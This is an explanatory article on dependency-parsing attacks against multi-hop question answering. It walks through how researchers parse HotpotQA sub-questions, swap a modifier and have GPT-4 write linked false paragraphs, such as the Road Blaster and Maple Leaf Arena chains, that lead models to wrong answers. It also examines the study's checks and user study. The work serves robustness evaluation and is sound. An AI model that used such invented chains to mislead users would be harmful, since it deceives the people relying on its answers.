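# Dependency-parsing attacks on multi-hop reasoning in language models

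## Multi-hop questions, dependency parses and misleading text

A multi-hop question is meant to be answerable only by combining two or more facts. Researchers use these questions to test whether language models can combine information from different texts. A dependency-parsing attack makes that test harder. The researchers use the question's dependency parse, a tree of the grammatical links between its words, to find a word they can change so that the question has a different answer. They then produce text that answers the changed question and give it to the model with the original question.

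The central study of these attacks, *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, by Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), opens with an example about an arcade game. The question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 "overhead view, vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway". It never names the game. One Wikipedia paragraph identifies Spy Hunter as a game of that description, and another describes Highway Pursuit, a remake of Spy Hunter by Adam Dawes. Getting to Dawes takes two hops, a hop being one step of reasoning that uses one fact to obtain an intermediate or final answer. Spy Hunter is the bridge entity, the unnamed intermediate answer that links one hop to the next. The question splits into two sub-questions, each with a single hop:

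- Which 1983 overhead-view vehicular combat game did Bally Midway develop? (Spy Hunter)
- Who created the 2003 remake of Spy Hunter? (Adam Dawes)

The two questions form a chain because nobody can write the question about the remake without knowing which game it remakes.

Bhuiya and colleagues then added two invented paragraphs to the material. One describes Road Blaster, a vehicular combat game that Atari Corporation developed in 1983. The other credits the 2003 remake of Road Blaster to Jonathan Fields. The genre and both dates match the question, but the developer does not. Linked paragraphs that lead to a wrong answer and fail one condition of the question form a false chain. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered "Adam Dawes" without the invented paragraphs and "Jonathan Fields" with them, although the two true paragraphs were still there.

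### HotpotQA and its scoring

The Spy Hunter question comes from HotpotQA, a dataset that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. They showed crowd workers pairs of paragraphs, asked for questions that required both, and collected 112,779 questions. They aimed for about three in four to be bridge questions, written from two articles connected by a hyperlink. The rest are comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. These name both entities, so there is no bridge entity to find.

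In the dataset's distractor setting, the model receives the question and ten paragraphs in shuffled order. Two are gold paragraphs, each containing a fact needed for the correct answer. The other eight are distractor paragraphs, which are not needed for the answer and may mislead the model. Yang and colleagues retrieved them from Wikipedia by using the question as a query for tf-idf, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The distractors tend to sound relevant, but anything misleading in them is accidental.

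Two scores measure the answers. *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind an earlier reading dataset, set the convention that HotpotQA follows. Exact match (EM) gives one point if the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer and nothing otherwise. F1 gives credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If *P* is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and *R* the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, then

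F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the reference is "Adam Dawes" and the model answers "the programmer Adam Dawes". Scoring ignores the article "the", which leaves three words, two of them correct. So *P* = 2/3, *R* = 2/2 = 1, and F1 = (4/3) / (5/3) = 0.8, while EM is 0. Papers average the scores over all questions and usually multiply by 100. Because F1 measures only word overlap, the answer "Adam Fields" would score 0.5, even though that name appears in none of the paragraphs.

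Yang and colleagues' model scored 45.46 EM and 58.99 F1 on the distractor test questions. Crowd workers reached 91.40 F1 when scored against one another on a sample of 1,000 questions. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Vinayak and Hu, 2026) used the same dataset to compare systems that must search a shared collection for their own paragraphs. The best system, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 80.7 F1.

### Heads, dependents and labels

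A program needs the grammatical role of each word to change what a question asks for by changing one word, and a dependency parse provides these roles. The labels in Bhuiya and colleagues' attack come from Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating grammar that linguists have applied to more than 100 languages. De Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021) set out the theory behind it in *Universal Dependencies*. Every word in a sentence depends on exactly one other word, its head, except the root, which is usually the main verb. Each link carries one of 37 labels for the grammatical relation, some with subtypes after a colon.

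Here is the parse of "Which arena hosted the home games?", a simplified version of another sub-question from the 2024 study:

| Word | Head | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Which | arena | det |
| arena | hosted | nsubj |
| hosted | none | root |
| the | games | det |
| home | games | compound |
| games | hosted | obj |

The word "home" depends on "games" and narrows its meaning, which makes it a modifier. Replacing it with "playoff" preserves the structure of the parse tree, but the answer may now be a different building. The word "arena" is the main entity, which the sub-question asks for, and the attack does not change it. A fixed set of rules over the dependency labels distinguishes modifiers from main entities.

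In their scheme, de Marneffe and colleagues make content words the heads and attach grammatical words to them. In "the team played in the arena", the noun "arena" depends directly on "played", and "in" depends on "arena". A program can therefore go straight from a verb to the words for the things involved in the event, without passing through prepositions.

The attack relies on twelve relations. Most of the examples below come from de Marneffe and colleagues, but the Clinton and Dole pair and the relative clause come from the *nsubj* page of the Universal Dependencies online guide.

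| Label | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| nsubj | subject of a clause | *Clinton* in "Clinton defeated Dole" |
| nsubj:pass | subject of a passive verb | *Dole* in "Dole was defeated by Clinton" |
| obj | direct object | *note* in "Maria has left a note" |
| obl | other noun attached to a verb, in English often after a preposition | *ease* in "She solved the problem with ease" |
| det | article or similar word, including "which" | *these* in "these books" |
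| amod | adjective attached to a noun | *mathematical* in "mathematical problem" |
| nmod | noun attached to another noun | *chair* in "the office of the chair" |
| nummod | number that counts a noun ("second" is an amod) | *three* in "three books" |
| compound | part of a compound word | *home* in "home games" |
| flat | later part of a name with no clear head | *Mugabe* in "Robert Mugabe" |
| appos | second description of the same thing | *president* in "Robert Mugabe, the former president" |
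| acl:relcl | relative clause, attached through its verb | *existed* in "viewpoints that existed" |

### Right answers without chaining

A model that answers "Adam Dawes" may not have made both hops. A shortcut is any route to the correct answer that skips an intended hop. Many shortcuts depend on a surface cue, a feature such as shared words or answer type that can lead the model to an answer without the reasoning.

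The formal definition of the task in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) requires that some set of two or more texts in the context entail the answer. The survey adds this condition to rule out single-hop questions, but such questions can still meet it, because if one paragraph entails the answer by itself, then so does that paragraph together with any other.

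HotpotQA contains many such questions. One asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve was created to protect. The reader is meant to learn that this animal is the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal. The others describe reserves, islands and a French commune, so a reader can find the name without learning what the reserve protects.

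In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) measured how well a model could answer multi-hop questions without chaining facts across paragraphs. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model proposes an answer and scores the possibility that the paragraph contains no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph where this score is lowest. The model passes no information between paragraphs, so it cannot use a bridge entity from one to help it read another.

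This single-hop model scored 67.08 F1 on HotpotQA's validation questions in the distractor setting. The highest leaderboard score that Min and colleagues list for a system designed for several hops, as of March 2019, was only slightly higher, at 69.76 on the separate test questions.

F1 gives credit for partial answers and lucky guesses, so the model's score does not show that two thirds of the questions need no chaining. On comparison questions that need both facts, such as which of two writers was born first, the model scored 54.46 F1, close to chance. On bridge questions, it may sometimes have guessed between two or three candidates of the right type, a possibility that Min and colleagues raised but did not test.

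Their hand count is the better evidence. They sorted 100 bridge questions, taking all the supplied paragraphs into account, and judged that 27 required several hops. Another 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo case. In 26, the question included more conditions than it needed. For example, one describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures at some length, although the company had only one founder. Eight were plain single-hop questions, and the remaining four had wrong or ambiguous answers. Because the sample was only 100 questions, the figure of 27 could be off by about nine points. Comparison questions were somewhat better, since 45% needed both facts and another 36% needed them in some contexts.

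Yang and colleagues had estimated that about 6% of their questions were answerable from one of the two gold paragraphs. Their sample differed from Min and colleagues' because it included comparison questions, but the larger difference is probably in what the two teams judged. Yang and colleagues classified the reasoning a question calls for, while Min and colleagues looked at which shortcuts the surrounding paragraphs allow.

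People can also answer many of these questions without all the evidence. Graduate students in language processing scored 87.37 F1 on 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs in front of them, and another group scored 82.06 with one gold paragraph missing. Min and colleagues also cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word, so the bonobo question becomes "What is the former name". Their single-paragraph model still scored 52.13 F1, which suggests that it relied heavily on answer type.

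The researchers tried to remedy this with harder distractors. From the 50 paragraphs that best matched each question, they chose the eight that their own model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell to 46.84 because its old shortcut no longer worked as well. After retraining on distractors of the same kind, it recovered to 60.10 by learning other shortcuts, without gaining any ability to connect paragraphs.

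BERT learned patterns specific to HotpotQA from the dataset's training questions. A large language model can usually attempt the task without such training, so it has less opportunity to learn these patterns. It may instead have already learned the answer. Jenkins and colleagues account for this when they weight questions by difficulty, which they measure by prompting the model with each question several times and counting how often it is right. Bhuiya and colleagues also cite findings that benchmark questions have leaked into training data.

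### Two ways to attack a question

An attack here is a test in which a researcher changes the context or the question and checks whether the model's answer responds as it should. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) defines an adversary as a function that takes a paragraph, a question and its answer, and returns a new paragraph, question and answer. A person must judge the new answer correct for the new question and paragraph, and the new example must stay close to the old one.

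Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to the end of a paragraph, leaving the question and its true answer unchanged. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", chose a fake answer, and produced the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar before the sentence was added. Across sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst case, because the method tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the most damaging one. Human F1 fell by only 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random instead.

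The models fail to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it, a weakness Jia and Liang call overstability.

Rewriting the question is a different test, and the correct response depends on whether the rewrite changes the meaning. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a model that changes its answer is oversensitive to wording. If the meaning changes, the answer should usually change too, and a model that repeats its old answer is again overstable. Jia and Liang avoided paraphrases because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, which makes true paraphrases hard to generate automatically.

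Bhuiya and colleagues' method is an added-text attack, although it begins by rewriting the question. The rewritten question serves only to generate the false paragraphs, and the model under test never receives it. Each invented paragraph replaces a retrieved one, so a context with two of them still has ten paragraphs: two gold, two invented and six ordinary. Jia and Liang's added sentence stands alone, whereas the invented paragraphs are linked by their own bridge entity, Road Blaster. A model can end up at Jonathan Fields by only matching words, or by making both hops properly but overlooking the name Bally Midway.

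## How a parse selects the words to change

The attack by Bhuiya and colleagues starts with a multi-hop question and its two sub-questions, and ends with a pair of invented paragraphs. In between, a program has to find a word that it can replace without changing what kind of thing the question asks for. The procedure has five steps:

1. Parse the sub-questions.
2. Use the question word to find the main entity, which stays as it is.
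3. Collect the modifiers of the other nouns.
4. Replace a modifier with an invented name or another plausible word.
5. Have GPT-4 write two linked paragraphs that answer the altered sub-questions, and swap them for two ordinary distractors.

For example, one question asks how many people "the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games" can seat. One gold paragraph identifies the ice hockey team's arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée in Lewiston, Maine, and the other gives its capacity as 3,677 seats. The attack changes "home" to "playoff" and leads to a different arena with room for 4,500.

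### Where the sub-questions come from

Bhuiya and colleagues used questions already split in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020), which covered 1,000 of HotpotQA's bridge questions. A neural network trained on 400 annotated examples predicted where to cut each question, and handwritten rules turned the pieces into two sub-questions.

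Their program then looked for the bridge entity among the titles of the two gold paragraphs. If only one title appeared in the other's paragraph, that title was the bridge. If each title appeared in the other's paragraph, the program chose the one that was in neither the question nor the answer. For the hockey question, both tests select the Colisée, because the paragraph about the team names the arena and the question already contains the team's name.

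Annotators checked the results. They removed questions that did not need several hops and corrected faulty sub-questions. For example, the program produced "Which movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York Police detective?", and the annotators changed "starring" to "stars". They did not catch everything. Bhuiya and colleagues print the two hockey sub-questions as follows:

- Which arena the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games?
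- How many people can the Androscoggin Bank Colisée seat?

The arena question lacks "did" and "in", but its meaning is clear.

Splitting the question first makes the parse easier to use. The full hockey question contains two wh-words, "where" and "how", but only "how" introduces the question. Each sub-question has a single wh-word, so the program can always start from that word.

### Finding the main entity

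Here is a parse of the arena question, worked out by hand from the Universal Dependencies guidelines.

| Word | Head | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Which | arena | det |
| arena | played | obl |
| the | Maineiacs | det |
| Lewiston | Maineiacs | compound |
| Maineiacs | played | nsubj |
| played | none | root |
| their | games | nmod:poss |
| home | games | compound |
| games | played | obj |

"Arena" is an obl because it gives the place where the team played. "Lewiston" and "home" follow the convention on Universal Dependencies' *compound* page that nouns in a compound attach to the rightmost one. The label nmod:poss, for possessives, is a subtype of nmod.

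Bhuiya and colleagues find the main entity with three rules, one of which has two cases. The program tries them in order. The examples in this table are made up.

| Rule | Place of the wh-word in the parse | Main entity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is the root | Its subject | *capital* in "What is the capital of Maine?" |
| 2a | It is the determiner or subject of a noun | That noun | *arena* in "Which arena burned down?" |
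| 2b | It is the subject of a verb in a relative clause | The noun that the clause describes | *engineer* in "the engineer who designed the arena" |
| 3 | It depends on some other word | The subject of that word | *team* in "Where did the team play?" |

Universal Dependencies avoids making the verb "to be" a head. According to its *cop* page, which covers this verb, the root of a question like "What is that?" is the wh-word "What", and "that" is its subject. The subject of the wh-word is therefore the noun that the question asks about.

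In the hockey question, "Which" is the determiner of "arena". Since "arena" is a noun, it is the main entity.

The rules do not always return what a question asks for. "Where did the team play?" asks for a place but contains no noun for it, so the program protects "team" instead. "Who created the 2003 remake of Spy Hunter?" contains no noun for the person it asks about, and the rules return nothing useful. This does little harm, because the question has no main entity that the program could change by mistake.

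None of the rules applies to "How many people can the Colisée seat?" because "How" depends on "many", which has no subject. The main entity is plainly "people", but the procedure, taken literally, could select "many" as a modifier to replace. The hockey example avoids this because the program alters only the arena question. Bhuiya and colleagues released their code, so anyone reusing the method can check how it treats such cases.

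### Finding the modifiers

The program next looks for nouns that depend on another word as its subject, object or oblique (labelled nsubj, nsubj:pass, obj and obl). In the hockey question, these nouns are "arena", "Maineiacs" and "games". The program skips "arena" because it is the main entity.

It then collects the words that depend on the remaining nouns as nummod, amod, nmod, compound or flat. The two candidates are "home", which narrows down "games", and "Lewiston", which narrows down "Maineiacs". Either could start a false chain. If the program replaced "Lewiston" with an invented town, the false paragraphs would describe the home arena of a different team. The possessive "their" would be a third candidate if the program counts nmod:poss as a kind of nmod, which the published rules don't specify.

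The same steps account for the false chain about Road Blaster. One sub-question was which 1983 overhead-view vehicular combat game Bally Midway developed. "Game" is the main entity, so the program keeps its date and genre. The only other noun phrase is the developer's name, so the invented game matches the question in everything but its developer.

Before it collects any modifiers, the program also checks for an appos link, which marks a second description of the same thing, between a named entity and either of the two words in the relation. If it finds none, it goes on to the modifiers. The paper gives no reason for the check, but it may be there because changing a modifier in such a description would not change who the question is about. In "Robert Mugabe, the former president", for example, the name would still identify Mugabe if "former" became "first", and the change would only add a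 description that might be false. The rules do not say what the program does when it finds such a link. It may skip the noun or replace the name.

### Why the noun itself stays

Bhuiya and colleagues change modifiers rather than the nouns they modify because changing a noun often turns the question into nonsense, while changing a modifier alters the meaning but leaves most of the question intact.

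The earlier attack in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?* (Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil, 2021) shows how such nonsense arises. It also uses dependency parses, but to turn a question into a false statement. A program finds the question word in the parse, marks the words grouped with it, and applies one of eight rules to produce a statement with a gap for the answer. For example, "What is the oldest cafe in Paris?" becomes a statement that something is the oldest cafe in Paris. The program then fills the gap with a random answer. In one version of the attack, it also replaces a named entity from the question, or a noun or verb if there is no named entity.

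One question asks for an example of a programming language used to write macros. The program replaced "macros" and produced the sentence "Homeostasis is an example of a programming language used to write Aeronautics." A careful reader would not believe this, but multilingual BERT, which was trained on many languages, answered "Homeostasis". On English questions from SQuAD, the version of the attack that changes one entity reduced the model's F1 from 89.0 to 38.3.

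Models of that generation could thus fail on a nonsensical sentence if it resembled the question. Such a failure reveals little about whether a model keeps track of the question's conditions. Testing that requires false text that is believable and differs from the truth in a detail that matters.

Bhuiya and colleagues cite earlier work by one of them for the idea that a small change can have a large effect on meaning. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) wrote football reports in which a few added words change the answer to a question. For example, the answer to "Who scored the farthest goal?" depends on whether Naomi Daniel "curled in" a goal from 26 metres or "almost curled in" the goal. The two reports share nearly all their words, so a model that picks the name beside the largest distance gets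 one of them wrong.

In the earlier paper, Schlegel and colleagues changed the text and left the question alone, whereas Bhuiya and colleagues start by changing the question. Schlegel and colleagues warn that a program that edits existing passages cannot track how each edit changes the meaning, so people would still have to check the answers. They avoided this by generating their reports from templates, so they knew the correct answers in advance. Bhuiya and colleagues face the same problem because they work with existing questions and do not have that control. They reduce the risk by leaving the original question and the gold paragraphs unchanged, but they still have to make sure that the new paragraphs do not conflict with the old ones.

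### Choosing the new word

The program treats named entities differently from other words. Bhuiya and colleagues identify them with the entity recogniser in Stanza, a language-processing toolkit from Stanford. Its 18 entity types include people, places and organisations, but also dates, amounts and ordinals such as "second", so a year like "2003" counts as a named entity. In *Stanza*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report an F1 of 88.8 for the recogniser on English text.

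GPT-4 receives each name with its type and supplies another of the same type, such as a different company for a company. This keeps the altered question sensible. A question about the game that a company developed in 1983 would make no sense if a river's name replaced the company's.

To replace a modifier like "home" that is not a name, the program uses RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The program hides the modifier and takes RoBERTa's ten most probable words for the gap. Some may mean almost the same as the original word, and others may hardly fit, so Bhuiya and colleagues remove both kinds with three thresholds set by experiment.

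**Sentence similarity below 0.991.** A separate model converts the original and the altered question into vectors *u* and *v*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The program compares them by their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

Two identical sentences score 1. A score of 0.991 corresponds to an angle of about 7.7 degrees, so the altered question can still be very close to the original. The threshold must be this high because questions that differ in one word usually have similar vectors. The threshold removes replacements that leave the meaning of the whole question almost unchanged.

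The program also uses RoBERTa to compare the new word with the old one in isolation, and requires a similarity below 0.4. This is meant to exclude synonyms and other forms of the same word, such as "homes" for "home". With a synonym, the altered question would keep its old answer, and the invented paragraphs would contradict the gold ones.

**Probability above 0.001.** This threshold removes words that do not fit the sentence. It is needed even among the top ten predictions, because when one word is almost certain, the others may be very unlikely. Bhuiya and colleagues call the measure perplexity and describe it as the probability that RoBERTa gives the new sentence. The two are not the same. For a sentence of *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*,

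perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*),

so a high perplexity means an improbable sentence. The probability of the whole sentence is the product inside the brackets, and it shrinks with every word. Ten words with a probability of one half each give 1/1,024, which is already below 0.001. A threshold on that product would reject many ordinary questions. More likely, the figure refers to the probability of the new word in its gap or to an average per word. If it is the geometric mean per word, a floor of 0.001 is the same as a perplexity below 1,000.

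None of the three thresholds tests whether the altered question has a different answer. For instance, "hockey" might pass them as a replacement for "home". But the Maineiacs' home games are hockey games, so a paragraph that placed all their hockey games in another arena would contradict the gold paragraph. Bhuiya and colleagues looked for contradictions afterwards by reading the generated paragraphs.

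These thresholds apply to only about one in five of the attacks. Before Bhuiya and colleagues discarded any items, the procedure produced 132 by replacing words other than names and 547 by replacing names. GPT-4 chose the replacement names without a similarity or probability threshold.

### From an altered question to a false chain

At this point the program has an altered arena question, about playoff games, and the original question about seating. It removes the Colisée's name from the seating question and leaves a blank: how many people can this arena seat? GPT-4 receives both questions, the gold paragraphs and two words that it must not use as answers. It then works through the chain in order:

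1. It invents an answer to the question about playoff games, the Maple Leaf Arena.
2. It writes a paragraph in which the Maineiacs play their playoff games there.
3. It puts "Maple Leaf Arena" into the blank in the seating question.
4. It invents an answer to that question, 4,500, and writes a paragraph about the arena that includes this figure.

The blank connects the two invented paragraphs. If the seating question still contained the Colisée's name, GPT-4 would have to invent a new capacity for the real arena. The resulting paragraph would contradict the gold paragraph and have no link to the Maple Leaf Arena. With the blank, both invented paragraphs are about the same invented building, so a model can follow them from the Maineiacs to the Maple Leaf Arena to a capacity of 4,500. This chain fails only because the question is about home games.

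The prompt specifies paragraphs of about 75 to 100 words in the neutral tone of Wikipedia. They must not reveal that any of their content is invented or contradict the gold paragraphs. The prompt also forbids references to real people and organisations, but GPT-4 did not always follow this rule. For example, the developer in the Road Blaster paragraph is Atari Corporation, which was a real company.

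Bhuiya and colleagues replace an ordinary distractor with each new paragraph, so the context does not grow. The invented paragraphs average 81.2 words and the originals 95.95. A context with one false chain is therefore typically about 30 words shorter than before, so extra length cannot explain why a model does worse on it.

The exchange removes two distractors that might have misled a model. This probably makes little difference, because Min and colleagues found that many of HotpotQA's retrieved distractors are weak. If anything, it makes the attack slightly milder than adding the same paragraphs without removing any.

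### Parser errors

Every word choice depends on the parse, and parsers make mistakes. Bhuiya and colleagues do not name the parser they used. Stanza is a likely candidate, since they used it to recognise names and it includes a Universal Dependencies parser.

Researchers measure a parser against sentences that people have annotated. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is roughly the percentage of words that the parser attaches to the correct head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) also requires the correct label. These are the published scores for Stanza on two collections of English text, EWT and GUM:

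| Version | Test collection | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza 1.0 | EWT | 86.22 | 83.59 |
| Stanza 1.5.1 | EWT | 88.90 | 86.77 |
| Stanza 1.5.1 | GUM | 90.49 | 88.24 |

The scores for version 1.0 come from Qi and colleagues, and those for version 1.5.1 from Stanford NLP's *Model Performance* page. They are only a guide to how well the attack's parser worked, because Stanza's default English model, which combines several collections, is not among the models Stanford NLP lists. The scores also cover the whole process from raw text, including sentence-splitting errors, which are rare with a single short question. On the other hand, some of the sub-questions are ungrammatical.

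Even a small error rate can add up when selecting a word depends on several links. To select "home" in the hockey question, the program needs the links from "Which" to "arena", from "games" to "played" and from "home" to "games". If each link had an independent 86.77% chance of being correct, all three would be correct in about 65% of cases. The actual share is probably higher, because links between neighbouring words, such as "home" and "games", are easier to parse than average.

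Many parser errors also leave the result unchanged. A parser might treat the ungrammatical arena question as a long noun phrase, with "arena" as the root and "played" as the verb of a relative clause. But "arena" would still be the main entity, and "home" would still modify "games". Confusing amod with compound also makes no difference, because the program accepts both.

Other errors would matter, and Bhuiya and colleagues' paper contains an example of what could go wrong. It gives "movie stars" as the main entity in the sub-question "Which movie stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York Police detective?", but "stars" is the verb here, and the question asks for a movie. The mistake may have come from a parser or be a slip in the text, but it is easy to make because "movie stars" is a common phrase. A parser that made it would have no verb to connect the movie with Schwarzenegger.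 The program might then miss "Schwarzenegger" and "former", both of which it could otherwise have changed.

Small changes in wording can also affect the parse. Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models with Adversarial Examples*, searched for edits that would mislead one of the best parsers of the time and found them for up to 77% of the sentences in a standard English collection. This is a worst case, because they looked for harmful edits on purpose. Bhuiya and colleagues' procedure needs to parse only the original sub-question, not the altered one, which reduces its exposure to this problem.

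When the parser makes an error, the model under test still receives the original question, and GPT-4 can still write fluent paragraphs from a clumsy one. The more likely problem is a false chain that differs from the true one in the wrong place. A chain that differs too much is easy to reject, so the test underestimates the model's weakness. If the chain does not really differ, the question may have two defensible answers, and a model could lose points for a reasonable response, which would exaggerate the effect of the attack.

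### Other limits of the procedure

Bhuiya and colleagues use one procedure for every question, although HotpotQA contains different types of reasoning. This caused few problems in their tests, because Tang and colleagues' dataset has only bridge questions. The procedure would be hard to apply to a comparison question, which has no bridge entity to blank out and replace with an invented one. Misleading text for such a question would need a different design, perhaps one using false facts about people with similar names.

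The method also requires sub-questions, and Bhuiya and colleagues call this its main limitation. They suggest that existing question-splitting programs could extend the attack to the rest of HotpotQA and to other datasets. Tang and colleagues had used such a program and still had people check all 1,000 items. Without that check, a badly split question would cause errors in the parse, and then in the choice of the main entity and the word to change.

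## Whether the attacked questions still have one right answer

The false chain in the hockey example ends at 4,500 seats, and the scoring counts that answer as wrong. This is fair only if 3,677 is still the only right answer after the invented paragraphs are added.

AddDoc, an older attack on HotpotQA, guards against creating a second right answer. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, copied the gold paragraph that contains the answer and altered the copy. One question concerns the headquarters of Tata Consultancy Services, where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as an engineer. In the copy, they changed "Mumbai" to "Delhi" and replaced the company's name, so the paragraph about Warrier no longer led to the copy. Without the change of name, the question would have had two conflicting answers. They read 50 of their examples and found no contradictions.

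Bhuiya and colleagues cannot remove this link, because a false chain has to lead from the question to the false answer. The false chain differs from the true chain only in the altered detail.

### Checks for contradictions

Bhuiya and colleagues checked whether the invented paragraphs contradicted the gold paragraphs or the reference answer. They read all 132 items in which the program had replaced an ordinary word, and a random 100 of the 547 in which it had replaced a name. They found no contradictions in the 100 name items. They found contradictions in 13 of the 132 ordinary-word items and discarded those 13.

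The check did not cover the other 447 name items. If 3% of all the name items were contradictory, a random sample of 100 would include none about one time in twenty, so the true rate could plausibly be that high. Even then, a model that failed every contradictory item would lose only about three points on average from a single false chain, less than the drops in the study. The paper acknowledges "no formal guarantee" against contradictions.

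Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which their added-sentence attack had made a model fail. This sample is more demanding because faulty items are likely to be more common among failures than in the whole set. They found one faulty item, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the added sentence still answered the question.

Judging such items is hard even for experts. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a study of what language models know about British public health guidance, two experts judged whether 150 generated multiple-choice questions were valid. They agreed on 81%, but most of that agreement could have come from chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was only 0.39. Bhuiya and colleagues do not report how many people read each item or how often the readers agreed.

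The invented paragraphs are shorter than the originals, but a short paragraph can support a second answer just as well as a long one can.

### The user study

Bhuiya and colleagues then gave the same 49 questions to five people, all with at least a college-level education. The questions were a random sample that excluded the 100 name items already checked. For each question, participants saw two sets of sentences. One set contained the sentences from the gold paragraphs that HotpotQA marks as relevant to the answer. The other contained only the sentences from the invented paragraphs that included one of GPT-4's invented answers.

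The participants chose from four or five options: the correct answer, the two invented answers, and the titles of the gold paragraphs if they weren't already included. For the hockey question, the options would be 3,677, 4,500, Maple Leaf Arena, Androscoggin Bank Colisée and Lewiston Maineiacs. Only two of these are numbers, so someone who guessed between them would be right half the time.

After each question, participants also had to say whether the two sources contradicted each other in a way that made an accurate answer impossible. The instructions included an example in which the sources disagree about who appointed a commission. Under the instructions, missing information did not count as a contradiction.

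The models had a harder task, because they received ten whole paragraphs and wrote their own answers. Bhuiya and colleagues accept that their test is simpler than HotpotQA. But it may be harder in one respect, because participants never saw the detail that rules out the false answer if it was in a sentence without an invented answer.

The study produced three scores from the same 245 answers:

| Score | Result | How it works |
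|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.6% | Every participant's answer counts separately |
| Combined | 84.6% | A question earns a full point if enough participants are right, and half a point if exactly two are right and no wrong option has more than two votes |
| Upper bound | 95.9% | A question counts as correct if at least one participant is right |

The published rule requires "more than 3" correct answers for a full point. Read literally, it gives nothing to a question with three correct answers but can give half a point to one with two. The intended threshold is probably three or more. If so, the percentages imply that most of the five participants were right on between 36 and 41 of the 49 questions. On at least eight questions, no more than two were right.

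An answer also counted as wrong if the participant reported a contradiction, whichever option they had chosen. Five questions had two such reports each, and none had more, so these questions account for ten of the 72 answers counted as wrong. If all ten answers had the correct option, counting them as right would raise the average to 74.7%. The average could rise further if other questions had a single report, but the paper does not give their number.

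Bhuiya and colleagues reread the five questions and found a real contradiction in one. They attributed the other reports to human error and waning attention. They prefer the combined score to the average because the combined score reduces the effect of individual misreadings. Although some participants told them informally that finding the answer was "a bit tricky" at times, they conclude "with certainty" that the distractors do not affect the correct answers and are not a problem for people.

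### Whether people were unaffected

The 70.6% average does not support such a strong conclusion. Misreading probably explains many of the errors, but a participant who overlooks "home" and chooses 4,500 has made exactly the mistake the attack encourages. A majority vote hides such errors. The models' scores are averages over single answers, so they should be compared with the average human score.

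The combined score is more relevant to a different issue, which is whether careful readers can agree on the answer. Most participants agreed on most questions, which is some evidence that those questions were still fair. The upper bound adds very little, because if five people each guessed between two plausible options, at least one would be right 96.9% of the time, slightly more often than in the study.

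Waning attention may not fully explain the errors either. If every answer had the same 70.6% chance of being right, all five participants would miss the same question only about once in 455 questions. They all missed two of the 49. Two questions are little evidence, but they suggest that some questions were hard for everyone. The false text may have caused this, or the original questions may have been difficult or had wrong reference answers.

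The participants never answered questions without the invented text, so there is no control condition to help separate these causes. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) shows how such a comparison helps. In it, 378 people judged whether texts expressed positive or negative sentiment. They were right on 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the texts that attacks had altered, so ordinary mistakes would explain less than half of their errors on the altered texts.

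Jia and Liang also had a control, and their result was more favourable to the attack. Adding a randomly chosen misleading sentence only slightly lowered the F1 of a majority vote of three crowd workers. F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 when they counted the worst result over up to five sentences. Among the questions that people answered correctly before this worst-case attack and incorrectly under it, only 27.3% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence. Bhuiya and colleagues do not report which wrong options their participants chose, so it is unclear how many of the errors followed the false chain.

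Some errors would have occurred without any attack. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports human results on 100 questions from another multi-hop dataset, each answered by three graduate students. The students averaged 80.67 EM, and taking the best answer to each question raised the score to 91.00, so a gap between average and best-case scores is normal.

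HotpotQA also has flawed questions. Yang and colleagues judged about 2% of a sample of their questions unanswerable. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found problems in up to 30% of the examples they took from three reading datasets, including HotpotQA. Most of the flawed questions had too many possible answers to list easily. Multiple choice avoids much of that problem, so having too many possible answers probably caused few of the errors in the user study.

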